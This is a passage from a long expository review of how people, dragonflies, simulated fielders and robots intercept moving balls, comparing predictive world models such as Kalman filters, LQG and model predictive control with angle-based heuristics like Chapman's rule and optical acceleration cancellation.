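Participants relied more on their expectations after the ball vanished. They pressed the button too late when gravity was stronger and too early when the ball was larger. These errors fitted a weight of about 0.5 on the familiar values of gravity and ball size. While the ball was visible, its size had hardly affected their paths, perhaps because people can judge a visible ball's size well enough with two eyes.

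The task may have encouraged prediction. People were instructed to head for the place where they thought the ball would land, and they had about three and a half seconds to cover three metres, which is walking pace. An outfielder sprinting after a line drive has less time to spare and has to catch a real ball. The virtual balls also met no air resistance, which could throw off the model's estimate of flight time by up to 10 per cent, though the error would fall below 50 milliseconds in the last half-second.

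The experiment does not show that people can rely on one look at the ball, although a University of Barcelona statement said that the model predicts how a person will move "just from an initial glance". The participants were told to follow the ball with their eyes, and did so more than 90 per cent of the time. They moved at about the same speed on short and long flights during the first half of the flight, and clear differences appeared only when 70 per cent of it had passed. Aguado Ramírez suggests that they began with a rough average flight time and refined it as they watched. However, the flights differed by only about 10 per cent, so small early differences in speed could have gone unnoticed.

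The result is compatible with the 2009 experiment. Under normal gravity, the predictive model and generalized OAC produce almost the same paths, so evidence for the heuristic from ordinary flights supports continuous prediction nearly as well. The flights that the computer altered in 2009 are harder to reconcile with prediction, because they broke the formula's assumption of steady gravity. But they did not rule out a fielder who keeps revising the prediction, as the one in the new model does.

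### Is a gravity constant a model?

As written, the predictive fielder has an explicit world model. A distinct set of calculations estimates when and where the ball will land, and the fielder uses these estimates to choose a speed. The model is very narrow and covers only the flight of one object along a parabola. It does not compare the results of different actions, so the fielder does not search.

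But the equations describe information that would be enough to produce the observed paths, and the brain may use that information in another form. For a ball of familiar size, 2s/g is a single number, about 0.045 for a football. A fielder could learn by practice to multiply the visual quantities by 0.045 without representing gravity, much as the earlier heating controller multiplies by 0.62 without a model of the house. An observer who knew the ball's size could still work out the strength of gravity from that number, so even this fielder would have a recoverable model, which a fielder using OAC lacks.

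In the usual Bayesian account of perception, people combine what they see with a prior, an expectation based on earlier experience. A prior for gravity could be a probability distribution that the brain stores and uses in this calculation, or it could be the researcher's way of describing regularities in the environment and the limits they place on performance. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the second reading, and allow that visual quantities might indicate the simulated gravity without any stored prior. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people's running is sensitive to gravity in a way that OAC does not explain, but much weaker evidence that people represent a model of falling bodies.

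### Catching in orbit

A ball in orbit does not speed up as it approaches, so it can be used to test whether people expect it to. *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?* (Faint, 2001) summarises an experiment in which McIntyre, Zago and colleagues had astronauts catch a 400-gram ball aboard the space shuttle. The ball came towards the hand from 1.6 metres above it at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 m/s.

On one theory, people time a catch by comparing the size of an object's image with how fast the image is growing. The ratio gives the exact time to contact when the object comes straight at the eye at a constant speed, so the method should work better in orbit, where a ball doesn't speed up as it falls, than on Earth. On Earth, the catchers began to turn their forearms about 200 milliseconds before contact, which matched the ball's arrival well. In orbit they started too early, as people would if they expected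 the ball to accelerate. If a catcher in orbit expects Earth's gravity and starts to move when the ball seems to be 0.2 seconds away, the movement will begin almost half a second before the slowest ball arrives.

The astronauts then reversed the forearm movement and still caught the ball, apparently correcting themselves by eye. Jörges and López-Moliner report that on the ninth and fifteenth days in space, the astronauts were still starting too early, although their movements had become smoother. The experimenters suggested that the cabin's obvious floor, ceiling and overhead lights encouraged the astronauts to keep treating one direction as down.

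On the ground, Zago and colleagues asked people to punch a ball as it dropped from behind a screen that showed its descent. When the image fell at a constant speed, people punched too early. They improved within five or six attempts, then levelled off, still less accurate than with normal acceleration. Practice with constant speeds did not worsen their timing for normally falling balls. They may have kept expecting gravity to speed up the ball and waited longer before moving, which left less of the flight to extrapolate. Baurès and colleagues objected that the real ball fell faster than its image, leaving only 24 milliseconds to hit it in the slowest condition instead of the 214 implied by its image. But the mismatch almost disappeared at the highest speed, and people still punched too early.

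Some researchers doubt that brains model physics at all. *Orienting Gaze Toward a Visual Target* (2025) argues that the laws of mechanics are conventions for measuring motion, and that it is questionable to look for them in the brain. That is a fair reason not to assume that neurons encode Newton's equations. But explaining the early catches requires only that the hand's timing depend in some way on how objects normally fall on Earth. The early catches also involve the hand, not the legs, so a fielder could use OAC to run to the ball and a forward model to catch it.

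### Deciding not to run

A fielder also has to know when to give up on a ball. Optical acceleration gives little help with this decision, because a ball one metre up and one metre away has the same elevation angle as a ball ten metres up and ten metres away. The fielder can tell that an adjustment is needed but not how large. Postma and colleagues reasoned that a fielder using optical acceleration cancellation (OAC) could recognise an uncatchable ball only by running at full speed and seeing that the optical acceleration had still not gone to zero.

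Six experienced players of ball sports ran for tennis balls, some of them out of reach, and shouted "no" as soon as they knew they could not make the catch. In the 218 trials with a shout, it came after 1.42 seconds on average and never before 0.8 seconds. The players were then running at an average of 46 per cent of their top speed. Some were standing still, and a few were moving the wrong way. Their peak speed before the shout averaged 54 per cent of their maximum and passed 90 per cent in only two trials. They never shouted "no" for a ball they went on to catch.

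People evidently use information about the ball's flight that OAC leaves out. An estimate of where and when the ball will land would supply it, since the distance to that place divided by the time left gives the speed required, which a fielder could compare with their own top speed. López-Moliner says that the new model explains judgements of whether a ball is catchable this way, but every ball in the Barcelona experiment landed within easy reach, so the claim still needs testing. Postma and colleagues instead favour the explanation that a visual quantity, which they have yet to identify, directly indicates whether a ball is catchable. They assumed that the shouts were accurate and did not check whether each abandoned ball was out of reach.

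The earlier eye-tracking study by Postma and colleagues limits how far one can take the predictive account. Steady looks at anything other than the ball made up only 0.2 per cent of the women's gaze, and their tracking fell off noticeably only in the last tenth of a second before a catch. López-Moliner says that elite athletes can normally run to the ball without looking at it, and these women were not elite outfielders. Still, people who watch the ball this closely have little need for a forecast that stays accurate for seconds without fresh information.

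### Dragonflies

Insects that catch others in flight face much the same task with far smaller brains. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the attacks of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions. In proportional navigation, a pursuer turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to its target is changing. This rule requires no prediction, and it explained the flight paths of both species.

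Dragonflies catch their prey on 83 to 97 per cent of attempts, according to the review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Their paths also resemble proportional navigation, but hundreds of recorded captures fit several other guidance rules just as well, so, as with fielders, the path alone could not show which rule they follow.

Matteo Mischiati, Huai-Ti Lin, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues therefore tracked the head and body separately. When a dragonfly turns its body, the prey's image would sweep across its eyes if its head did not compensate. The dragonfly rotated its head to keep its eyes on the prey, and the researchers attributed these rotations to prediction of both its own movements and the prey's. It used vision to respond to the prey's unexpected manoeuvres. HHMI, the American medical research institute where the team worked, described this as control that "incorporates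 both prediction and reaction". The prediction of the body's movement is a forward model in the strict sense because it starts from the animal's own commands, whereas Aguado and López-Moliner's formula predicts only the ball's movement.

The same dragonflies also follow rules much like a fielder's. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, describe a dragonfly that keeps the prey directly overhead, lines its body up with the prey's direction of flight and holds the prey's image in the sharpest part of its eye. It then only has to match the prey's speed and climb to reach it. The internal models help the dragonfly maintain these conditions while it turns, and it can reach the prey without first calculating where they will meet.

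## Simulated fielders: planners and heuristics compared

In a simulation, researchers know the mechanism that controls the fielder and can see how it makes the fielder run, whereas with a person or a dragonfly they have to infer the mechanism from the movement. Two German groups have used simulations this way. One built a fielder that predicts and plans, and found that on ordinary fly balls it runs much as Chapman's rule requires. The other tested predictive and angle-watching fielders on the same catches, disturbing them in various ways to see which would miss.

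### A fielder that plans

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes catching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that has to act on incomplete and error-prone observations. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity, the fielder's position and velocity on the ground, and the direction of the fielder's gaze. At each step the fielder chooses how hard and in which direction to push off, and how fast to turn its gaze.

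The simulated fielder works from a belief about the state, because it never has access to the true state. The belief consists of a best estimate, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how uncertain the estimate is. An extended Kalman filter updates the belief in two stages. First it moves the estimate forward in time using a model of how balls fly and runners move, which increases the uncertainty. Then it corrects the estimate using the latest observation, which reduces the uncertainty. Noisier observations lead to smaller corrections.

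Where the fielder looks determines how noisy the observations are. The variance of the error in the ball's apparent position is

σ² = s [σ_max² (1 − cos Ω) + σ_min²]

where s is the distance to the ball and Ω is the angle between the fielder's gaze and the ball. When the fielder looks straight at the ball, only the small σ_min term remains. At 90 degrees the large σ_max term counts in full, so a fielder who looks away has to rely mostly on prediction.

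The direction of gaze also limits the fielder's running speed. The fielder can push with at most F₁ + F₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the push and the horizontal direction of gaze. Belousov and colleagues fitted the two constants to Usain Bolt's sprints and to records for backwards running. A bachelor's thesis from the same group, Ebeling (2019), *Experimental validation of an MPC-POMDP model of ball catching*, gives F₁ as 7.5 m/s² and F₂ as 2.5 m/s². The maximum push is therefore 10 m/s² forwards, 7.5 sideways and 5 backwards. A damping force grows in proportion to speed, so the fielder's top speed backwards is half its top speed forwards.

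The fielder tries to minimize a cost with four parts:

J = w₀ ‖μ_b − μ_c‖² + w₁ tr Σ_N + w₂ Δt ∑ tr Σ_k + Δt ∑ uᵀMu

The first term is the squared distance the fielder expects between itself and the ball when the ball lands. The second is its uncertainty at that moment, measured by the trace (tr), which adds up the separate variances. The third is its uncertainty at every step before then, and the last is effort, which rises with the square of each push or turn u. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ and the matrix M set how much each term counts.

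At every step, the fielder computes the series of pushes and gaze turns that would minimize this cost until the ball lands. It carries out the first of them, takes a new observation and plans again. This is model predictive control, the same method used by the heating controller that simulates the weather. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner assumes that future observations will match its predictions exactly. Observations reach it after a delay that imitates human reaction time. This fielder has an explicit world model in the fullest sense, because it predicts the results of its own possible actions and chooses between plans by their predicted cost.

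### Easy catches and long balls

Belousov and colleagues first gave the planner a catch like those in McLeod's experiments. The ball flew 15 metres in three seconds, and the fielder started about six metres from where it landed. The fielder kept its gaze on the ball and ran along a slightly curved path, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, as OAC requires, and the bearing stayed constant to within five degrees, as CBA requires. The fielder's gaze turned in step with the bearing, which the researchers take as the mark of GOAC, and the ball's image followed a nearly straight line, as LOT requires. All four rules held about as precisely as they do for people, even with every distance doubled.

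Nobody had programmed these rules into the fielder. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) point out in *Computational elements of natural vision* that the model "neither measures nor represents any of the angles". (Rothkopf was also one of the 2016 researchers.) Chapman's derivation suggests part of the reason the fielder's running fits the rules anyway. Anyone who runs at a constant speed and arrives with the ball will see the tangent rise evenly, whatever made them run that way. The planner's penalty for effort grows with the square of the push, so a few hard pushes add more to the penalty than many gentle ones. This gives the planner some reason to spread its running over the whole flight instead of sprinting to the landing place and waiting.

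The rules failed when the ball went over the fielder's head. In one setting, the ball flew for three seconds and landed about 14 metres from where the fielder started. If the fielder's top speed is 12 m/s forwards and 6 m/s backwards, then starting from rest with the pushes above, it can cover about 23 metres in that time running forwards but only about 11 running backwards, so it can't reach this ball while facing it. The planner turned away, ran towards where it expected the ball to land, and turned back to follow the ball once it was close. Its uncertainty about the ball grew while it looked away and shrank when it looked back. None of the four rules described this run, even in the last steps, when the fielder was watching the ball again.

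Willie Mays made his catch in roughly this way, though Belousov and colleagues did not compare their planner with any recorded catch. No one in the group had tested the prediction on people by 2019, when Ebeling proposed an experiment. A machine would throw balls that land 14 metres away after about two seconds, and each participant would try at least five times from each of six starting places. Based on simulations, Ebeling predicted that fielders who start more than about six metres from the landing place would look away from the ball, and that those within about five metres would not. In 2025, Rothkopf and Hayhoe still described overhead balls as a way to distinguish between the explanations.

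People may need to look away less than predicted. Ebeling notes that the simulated fielder has a gaze but no separate body, so "forwards" means wherever it is looking. A person can run forwards while looking over one shoulder, losing less speed than the simulated fielder would.

### When the planner reacts and when it predicts

Belousov and colleagues then varied two ratios to see how the planner's behaviour would change. The first compares how unpredictable the ball's flight is with how badly the fielder sees it. The second is reaction time divided by flight time. This is about 0.07 for an outfielder who reacts in 200 milliseconds to a three-second fly ball, and 0.5 for a catcher with the same reaction time whose ball might arrive in 0.4 seconds. The researchers repeated the 14-metre catch with different reaction delays and amounts of randomness in the ball's flight, kept everything else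 fixed, and averaged ten trials for each combination. They then counted how often the fielder turned to look at the ball.

| | Short reaction delay | Long reaction delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable flight** | Turns to the ball as soon as it can and follows it to the end | Runs to the predicted landing place without looking back |
| **Unpredictable flight** | Alternates several times between running and looking | Misses the ball |

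Prediction helps when the model is good and new information would arrive too late to use. When the ball's flight is very random, a forecast several seconds ahead is little better than a guess, and the fielder should do better by continuing to watch the ball. There is therefore reason to expect the same person to do both. This would also explain why findings about running differ from findings about the last half-second of a catch, when the hand has far less time to respond than the legs had.

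The table leaves out the purely reactive running seen in the easy catches because the fielder could not have made this catch while watching the ball throughout. Belousov and colleagues report that from other starting places, the fielder runs purely reactively in most cases where the flight is unpredictable and the delay is short. "Reactive" describes only the fielder's behavior. Even when it watches the ball all the way, it still predicts the landing at every step and chooses the optimal plan.

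### The same path from different mechanisms

Even when people's running fits OAC, they may not be using it. The planner predicts constantly and has no rule about angles, yet an observer who measured only its easy catches would find good support for four heuristics and no sign of its model of ball flight.

McLeod and colleagues found that a simulated fielder who used GOAC, with no model, followed a path "indistinguishable" from a real fielder's. If a planner and a heuristic both produce humanlike running, the running alone cannot show which of them people use, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Belousov and colleagues describe their result as an explanation at the computational level, which specifies the problem a fielder faces and what a good solution looks like. A brain might reach that solution by planning, by a rule learned through practice, or by a mixture of the two.

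In the published NIPS reviews of *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), one reviewer's main complaint was that the paper contained only simulations and no data from people catching balls. Another asked why a reactive rule could not also produce the simulated fielder's turn. For example, a fielder might start running forwards whenever some angle changes too fast, or turn and run for a fixed time, without forecasting anything. Belousov and colleagues wrote that only an internal model could explain the planner's reliance on future beliefs. That is true of their planner, because they built it with such a model, but it doesn't show that a person who makes the same run has one.

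The reviewers also questioned how far the heuristics had emerged without being built in. The third part of the cost function penalizes uncertainty throughout the flight, which directly rewards keeping the ball in view, and one reviewer asked how this differed from a heuristic. Belousov and colleagues had noted in the paper that an exact solution would include this preference automatically, but they had to add it because their method plans as if future observations will match predictions. Another reviewer asked how sensitive the results were to the weights and noise settings, and pointed out that planning this way yields only an approximately optimal policy. The agreement with the heuristics is still striking, since no term in the cost function contains an angle's rate of change. But "optimal" in the title means approximately optimal for a cost function that the researchers chose.

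Planners and heuristics that behave alike on ordinary catches may still differ when the ball is out of reach. A planner continuously estimates how far it will end up from the ball, so it could detect early that it won't get there. Postma and colleagues found that people do this and that optical acceleration cancellation (OAC) cannot explain it.

Rothkopf and Hayhoe hope to learn more from inverse modelling, in which researchers calculate the noise, costs and beliefs that would make a planner produce the recorded behaviour. In laboratory tracking tasks, these methods have recovered people's perceptual uncertainty and even their false beliefs about the experiment. According to Rothkopf and Hayhoe, nobody had yet applied them to long natural tasks. The methods also assume that the person plans, so they will produce costs and beliefs even for someone who follows a rule. To tell whether a person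 plans or follows a rule, researchers would need to compare how well each model predicts new catches, preferably ones where the predictions should differ.

### Predictors and angle rules in one simulator

Höfer, Raisch and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same simulator. They call controllers that work with positions and velocities Cartesian, and the others angular. The ball had the mass and size of a baseball. It left the bat at 45 degrees, at six speeds from 20 to 40 m/s, and landed up to 15 metres in front of or behind the fielder. The fielder could accelerate at 3 m/s² and reach 11 m/s. The researchers scored each catch by how far the fielder was from the ball when it landed. They ran the simulations in two dimensions, with the ball coming straight at the fielder, and repeated them in three with largely the same results.

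Their main predictor was linear-quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. It combines a Kalman filter with a rule for the best acceleration, which it calculates in advance from a model of the ball and a cost for missing and for effort. In the simplest case, with no drag and a heavy penalty for missing, the rule comes to

u = (3 / τ²) [(x_b − x_a) + (v_b − v_a) τ]

Here τ is the time left before the ball lands, x_b and v_b are the ball's horizontal position and speed, and x_a and v_a are the fielder's. The expression in square brackets is the distance by which the fielder will miss the ball if neither changes speed. If that distance is six metres with three seconds left, the fielder should accelerate at 2 m/s². With one second left, the same error would require 18 m/s², six times the simulated fielder's maximum acceleration.

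This controller's multipliers change as the landing approaches, whereas the heating regulator described earlier uses a fixed one. The controller therefore needs τ, which it calculates from the ball's estimated height and vertical speed. With drag, no formula gives τ, so the controller simulates the rest of the flight. Höfer and colleagues also included the planner that Belousov's group built, with a model of the ball that ignores drag.

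### Four ways to follow Chapman's rule

A fielder can keep the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising steadily by comparing its current rate of rise with a reference rate and running in or back to remove the difference. Höfer and colleagues proved that several published versions of Chapman's strategy do this and differ only in how they set the reference rate.

OAC compares the ball's current optical velocity with its velocity a moment earlier, which is a sixtieth of a second in a simulator that updates 60 times a second. Richard Marken's optical velocity control instead uses the same fixed reference velocity for every ball. The online demonstration *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models* runs the two side by side and presents OAC as the worse model. Its OAC fielder often keeps the optical acceleration near zero while the velocity slowly rises, and it misses balls that Marken's fielder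 catches.

Höfer and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. With no disturbances, every method brought the fielder almost exactly to the ball except the one with a fixed reference, which they set at 0.2 per second and dropped from later tests. They also proved that a fixed reference causes trouble because each starting place has one rate that suits it, and a fielder with the wrong rate first runs towards the place that rate would suit. For example, if a ball hit at 30 m/s lands about 92 metres away, the right rate for a fielder standing ten metres too deep is 0.2085 per second. A fielder who uses 0.1885 instead first heads for a point nearly 11 metres deeper still. In the simulation, this fielder ran away from the ball for 0.8 seconds before turning round, and only just had time to make the catch.

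These results can be reconciled. A fielder using OAC remembers only the previous instant, so small errors can accumulate unnoticed, as the demonstration shows. To correct this, the fielder can remember the rate at which this particular ball began to rise, rather than use one rate for every ball. Höfer and colleagues called this version COV-IO, for constant optical velocity with initial observation, and calculated that a late first look affects it little. A fielder who starts ten metres from the landing place and reads the rate after 5 per cent of the flight behaves as if they had started about half a metre from where they really did. Another version, COV-OAC, compares the present rate with the rate a sixth of a second earlier.

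The last two versions, COV-IO and COV-OAC, also cope better with noisy vision. If each reading of the tangent has a typical error of 0.001, a rate calculated from two successive readings has a typical error of about 0.085 per second, a third of the true rate in the earlier table. An acceleration calculated from three successive readings has a typical error of nearly 9 per second squared, whereas the true value for the fielder ten metres too deep is only about 0.05. COV-IO and COV-OAC need only the rate, and they average it over several readings. This supports the earlier reply to those who doubt that people can see optical acceleration.

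### Drag, noise and delay

Höfer and colleagues disturbed the flight with air resistance, a gust lasting a tenth of a second, and random jitter in the ball's position. They also gave the fielder random errors in sensing and movement, added delays of 200 or 400 milliseconds, and cut updates from 60 to ten per second.

| Condition | Predictive controllers | OAC | COV-IO and COV-OAC |
|---|---|---|---|
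| No disturbance | Almost no miss | Almost no miss | Almost no miss |
| Gust, 200 ms delay or slow updates | Little affected | Little affected | Little affected |
| Slight random noise | Good | Clearly worse | Good |
| Strong random noise | LQG slightly worse, Belousov's planner barely affected | Poor | Clearly worse |
| Wrong assumption about drag | Much worse | Does not apply | Does not apply |
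| Strong noise, gust and 400 ms delay together | Poor | Poor | Poor |

A Kalman filter handles noise well because it uses a model of how balls move. If a reading puts the ball half a metre from where it could plausibly be, the filter gives that reading little weight. An angle rule can only average its readings, and averaging over a longer period makes it slower to respond.

Drag has the opposite effect. For a ball hit at 30 m/s, Höfer and colleagues approximate drag by moving the ball 1.11t² metres back towards the batter after t seconds, or about 21 metres by the end of a 4.3-second flight. A simulated fielder that ignores drag will therefore initially predict a landing point about 21 metres too deep. The error shrinks as the fielder tracks the slowing ball, to about five metres halfway through the flight, but by then the fielder may have run a long way in the wrong direction.

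If something shifts the ball horizontally, the place where a fielder using Chapman's strategy must stand to keep the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising at the same rate shifts by the same amount, so the fielder doesn't need to know that drag exists. However, this proof only shows where the fielder should be, and a real runner may be unable to get there in time. Höfer and colleagues also treated spin as random jitter, so their simulations left out the systematic effects of spin that mislead fielders under the pop-ups McBeath and colleagues analysed.

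A predictor can also work with a model that is only slightly wrong. Ebeling gave the planner a model without drag or spin and had it chase balls subject to both. The planner first aimed for a point 15 metres from the launch, while the ball came down at about 14, and an error of one metre is much easier to correct than one of 21 metres. Because it kept replanning, it finished on average 0.15 metres from the ball, and all four heuristics still held.

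*The predictive outfielder*, which reports human experiments, describes predicting future states as essential for managing delays in motor planning. In Höfer's simulations, however, a 200-millisecond delay made little difference to the angle rules. A 400-millisecond delay caused misses only because it left the fielder too little time to reach the most distant balls, which the predictors also missed. Delay is therefore a weaker argument for prediction in running to a fly ball than it first appears. Höfer and colleagues did not simulate the movement of the hand, which has much less time.

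The results in the table depend on the test conditions, so they don't rank the strategies overall. The random noise was Gaussian, as LQG assumes, while the drag test gave the predictors false information about the ball. A predictor with the right drag model would have done well, and Höfer and colleagues suggest letting the controller estimate the drag during the flight, which would take more computation. The predictors also received noisy readings of the ball's position, including its distance, which is hard to judge with one eye or one camera. Höfer and colleagues concede that only experiments in real conditions can show whether drag or noise matters more.

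### Why an angle cannot be run forward

Predictors handle noise better and angles handle drag better, but Höfer and colleagues proved that the two cannot be combined in the obvious way, by giving the angle rule a predictive model, because the angle lacks the Markov property. A description of a system is Markov if it contains everything from the past that could help predict the future. The position and velocity of a ball in ideal flight meet this condition, since also knowing where the ball was a second ago would not improve the prediction.

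The tangent of the elevation angle is different because its present value is not enough to predict its next one, as the earlier example shows. For a ball with horizontal and vertical speeds of 20 m/s, the tangent reaches 0.49 after two seconds for a fielder standing at the landing place, and after about 2.8 seconds for a fielder ten metres too deep. One second after reaching 0.49, it is 0.74 for the first fielder and 0.36 for the second. Neither fielder moved and nothing random happened, so no function of the present tangent can predict both values. Höfer and colleagues proved that the tangent's rate of rise and its acceleration, each taken alone, fail in the same way.

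Standard methods of optimal control, including LQG, require a Markov state, so an engineer cannot replace positions with an angle and keep the rest of the controller. OAC is a heuristic in a strong sense because the quantity it controls does not contain enough information to predict its own next value.

But an agent that sees only angles may still be able to predict by combining its observations over time into a richer state, much as the Kalman filter estimates velocity from a series of positions. Höfer and colleagues suggest that the tangent and several of its derivatives might come close enough to a Markov state for an approximate model. The simulated fielder in *The predictive outfielder* similarly combines several visual quantities to predict where the ball will land.

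Höfer and colleagues conclude that the choice between positions and angles matters more than whether the controller has a model. Their proof partly supports this by showing that using angles rules out the usual kind of model. Their simulations cannot test the rest of the conclusion, because all the controllers that used positions made predictions, and none that used angles did. To separate the two effects, they would need to test a controller that uses positions without a model, or one that predicts from a history of angles.

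### Learning Chapman's rule from a camera

Chapman derived his rule with algebra. Höfer and colleagues tested whether a simulated fielder could find it by trial and error. The fielder's camera had a single row of 18 pixels covering 180 degrees, in which the ball appeared as a small patch. The fielder had no built-in information about angles, gravity or landing places. Its policy multiplied each pixel by a weight, added up the results and multiplied the total by one further number to get an acceleration.

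CMA-ES, a search method that repeatedly tests slightly altered policies and favours the better ones, adjusted the policy's parameters. It scored each policy by its worst miss over a set of balls, starting with the easiest and adding harder ones until there were 30, half of them with drag and none with random noise. Training on all 30 from the start gave significantly worse results. The search also mildly penalised weights that varied unevenly between neighbouring pixels, because objects in an image cover neighbouring pixels.

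The researchers tried nine kinds of input. The best combined the current change in the image with the change at the start of the flight. It brought the fielder to within 0.03 metres of the ball on average, in tests that included speeds and distances not used in training. Replacing the change at the start with the change five-sixths of a second before the current moment raised the average miss to 0.19 metres. Adding the images themselves to the best input raised it to 0.61 metres, and none of the other six inputs was competitive.

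The two best learned policies were versions of Chapman's strategy. Höfer and colleagues had built COV-IO and COV-OAC by hand for the same camera. The better learned policy chose the same direction as COV-IO 89 per cent of the time, and the other matched COV-OAC 77 per cent of the time. In the part of the image where the ball appeared, the learned weights matched the COV-IO weights almost perfectly and the COV-OAC weights approximately. Both learned policies slightly outperformed the hand-built ones, but they would fail if the ball came from the other side, which never happened in training.

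So optimization can produce a heuristic. The finished policy contains no model and makes no predictions, although the optimizer tested thousands of flights in a physics simulator to find it. This undermines the idea that a system trained to perform as well as possible must learn to predict and plan. It also means that Belousov's and Höfer's groups agree that running by Chapman's rule can be the best available solution.

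The experiment does not show that learning tends to produce heuristics rather than predictors. Höfer and colleagues state that a fixed linear policy excludes every Cartesian controller, because those need multipliers that change as the ball comes down. The search therefore could not have found a predictor. They add that a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one moment to the next, might learn one. The inputs narrowed the choice further, since the two that worked best were those from which a linear policy can calculate COV-IO and COV-OAC. Within these limits, the search did find the right weights from its misses alone. It is still unknown what a more flexible learner would find in the same task, especially with noisy vision or balls that pass overhead.

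## Robots that catch, run and play ball

The builders of a physical robot know its mechanism, but they can't choose the air resistance, camera errors or joint friction. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (Abeyruwan, Bewley and colleagues, 2023) compares a planner and a learned policy at catching thrown balls with the same robot.

### A planner and a learned policy on one robot

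The robot is an industrial arm on a rail, with the head of a lacrosse stick as its hand. A machine 3.9 metres away throws balls at a horizontal speed of 4.5 m/s, so the robot has less than 0.9 seconds to make the catch. Two fixed cameras track the ball, and a program extrapolates its path using Newtonian physics.

The planner uses model predictive control to search for the arm movement and catching time that minimize time and effort while putting the net on the ball's predicted path, facing it. To speed up the search, Abeyruwan and colleagues assumed that each joint accelerates at a fixed rate and then coasts. This leaves only eight numbers to find: a change of speed for the rail and each of the arm's six joints, and a duration. The planner finds them in about 43 milliseconds and repeats the search as the estimate of the ball improves.

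The learned policy is a neural network with only 3,255 parameters that outputs joint speeds in about 7 milliseconds. The training method tries slightly altered versions of the network on batches of throws and shifts the parameters towards the versions that score better. The policy went through 30,000 rounds of this training in a physics simulator before it ran on the real robot.

Both methods caught about 80 to 85 per cent of the machine's throws, but the planner did so without practice, while the policy needed another 40 rounds of 30 real throws to match it. With further practice, the policy did slightly better than the planner.

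The planner performed better than the policy under most changes. When the machine threw more slowly, at 4.1 m/s, the policy's success rate fell sharply and the planner's hardly changed. The planner also did better at angles outside the training range. Its performance dropped somewhat on faster throws, probably because it ran short of computing time. When people threw the balls by hand, the planner caught 68.9 per cent of 196 throws and the policy caught 2.0 per cent of 150.

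The policy also used a forecast, since its two inputs were the ball's predicted trajectory and the recent positions of its own joints. But it could not work out a suitable arm movement for an unfamiliar trajectory, as the planner could because it contained the geometry of the arm. The policy had learned only how to respond to throws like the machine's, about 60 per cent of which went to the right, and it made every catch with the arm in its right-hand pose. The experiment therefore compares planning with a small, narrowly trained policy, not with a heuristic that works without a forecast.

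*CushionCatch* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches on a mobile robot. A Kalman filter with a model of air drag predicts the ball's flight, and an optimizer chooses when to catch it and in what posture. A neural network trained on 302 recorded human catches controls only the cushioning motion after contact, which stops the ball from bouncing out. The robot caught 92.59 per cent of real throws, and the cushioning reduced the impact on its joints by 28.7 per cent. This division makes sense because the ball's collision with a container is harder to model than its flight.

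### Limiting what a policy knows about the state

A policy can also fail because it relies on details irrelevant to the task. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, gave human fielders as their example of how to avoid this. A fielder who watches one angle is unaffected by a change in the stands behind the ball. Pacelli and Majumdar tried to make reinforcement learning find such policies by itself, and tested the method in simulation.

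Their policy has two stages. One network compresses the camera image and its own previous output into a few task-relevant variables, x̃, and another chooses the action from these alone. Training minimizes

J = β E[∑ c_t] + ∑ I(x_t; x̃_t)

where c_t is the cost at time t, such as the distance from the ball when it lands, and β sets how much that cost matters. I(x_t; x̃_t) is the mutual information between the true state and the variables, or how much someone who knew the variables would learn about the state. If they revealed only whether the ball was to the left or right of the robot, and both were equally likely, it would be one bit. Pacelli and Majumdar tried several values of β and kept the policy with the least information whose cost stayed under a set limit.

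In one of their simpler tests, a robot on a five-metre line between a wall and a pit of lava has to stop three metres from the wall. Under a policy from ordinary training, the robot reads its position and drives straight to the goal. Under the information-limited policy, it drives left until it hits the wall, then right to the goal, wherever it started. When the researchers made the position sensor very noisy, the average penalty rose from 31 to 172 under the ordinary policy, but only from 36 to 37 under the limited one.

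In the ball-catching test, the robot moves along a line and uses a camera to see the ball against a red brick wall. The table gives the robot's average final distance from the ball.

| Condition | Ordinary policy | Information-limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Slight image noise (σ = 0.10) | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
| Strong image noise (σ = 0.25) | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
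| New backdrop 3 | 1.39 m | 0.26 m |
| New backdrop 1 | 1.83 m | 1.23 m |
| New backdrop 7, also reddish | 0.09 m | 0.15 m |

The limited policy loses some accuracy in familiar conditions and usually gains a great deal in unfamiliar ones, though it still fails with some backdrops. Pacelli and Majumdar also cite a theorem that limits how badly the policy can perform in changed conditions. The limit is a measure of risk plus the amount of information the policy uses. But the less information the policy uses, the smaller the changes the theorem covers, so the simulations support the method better than the theorem does.

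The trials do not show that the policy discovered the fielder's heuristic, because only the robot's starting place varied between them. The launch was always the same, so the ball always came down in the same spot, and a policy could succeed by working out where the robot was and driving to that spot.

The penalty limits what the policy's variables reveal about the present state, but the network's fixed weights can still contain facts about how the environment works. The lava robot, for example, hardly uses its sensor, but its behaviour depends on a wall being three metres from the goal, and an observer could work out that distance by watching the robot.

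### Humanoids with and without a predictor

By 2025, several groups had humanoid robots playing racket sports, which require the legs to bring the racket to the ball. *HITTER* (2025) describes a table tennis robot that combines a planner with a learned whole-body controller. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PACE*, trained a single policy to control the arm and legs, and gave it a small learned predictor. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Whole-Body Badminton via an Annealed Reinforcement Learning Curriculum*, built two versions of a badminton robot, one with a predictor and one without.

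| Robot | What a separate component predicts during play | Component | Real returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HITTER* | Where and when the ball will cross an imaginary plane | Physics-based planner | 24 of 26 |
| *PACE* | The ball's highest point after the bounce | Small neural network | 19 of 31 |
| Badminton, with predictor | Where and when to hit, and the racket's angle | Kalman filter with a drag model | 42 of 46 |
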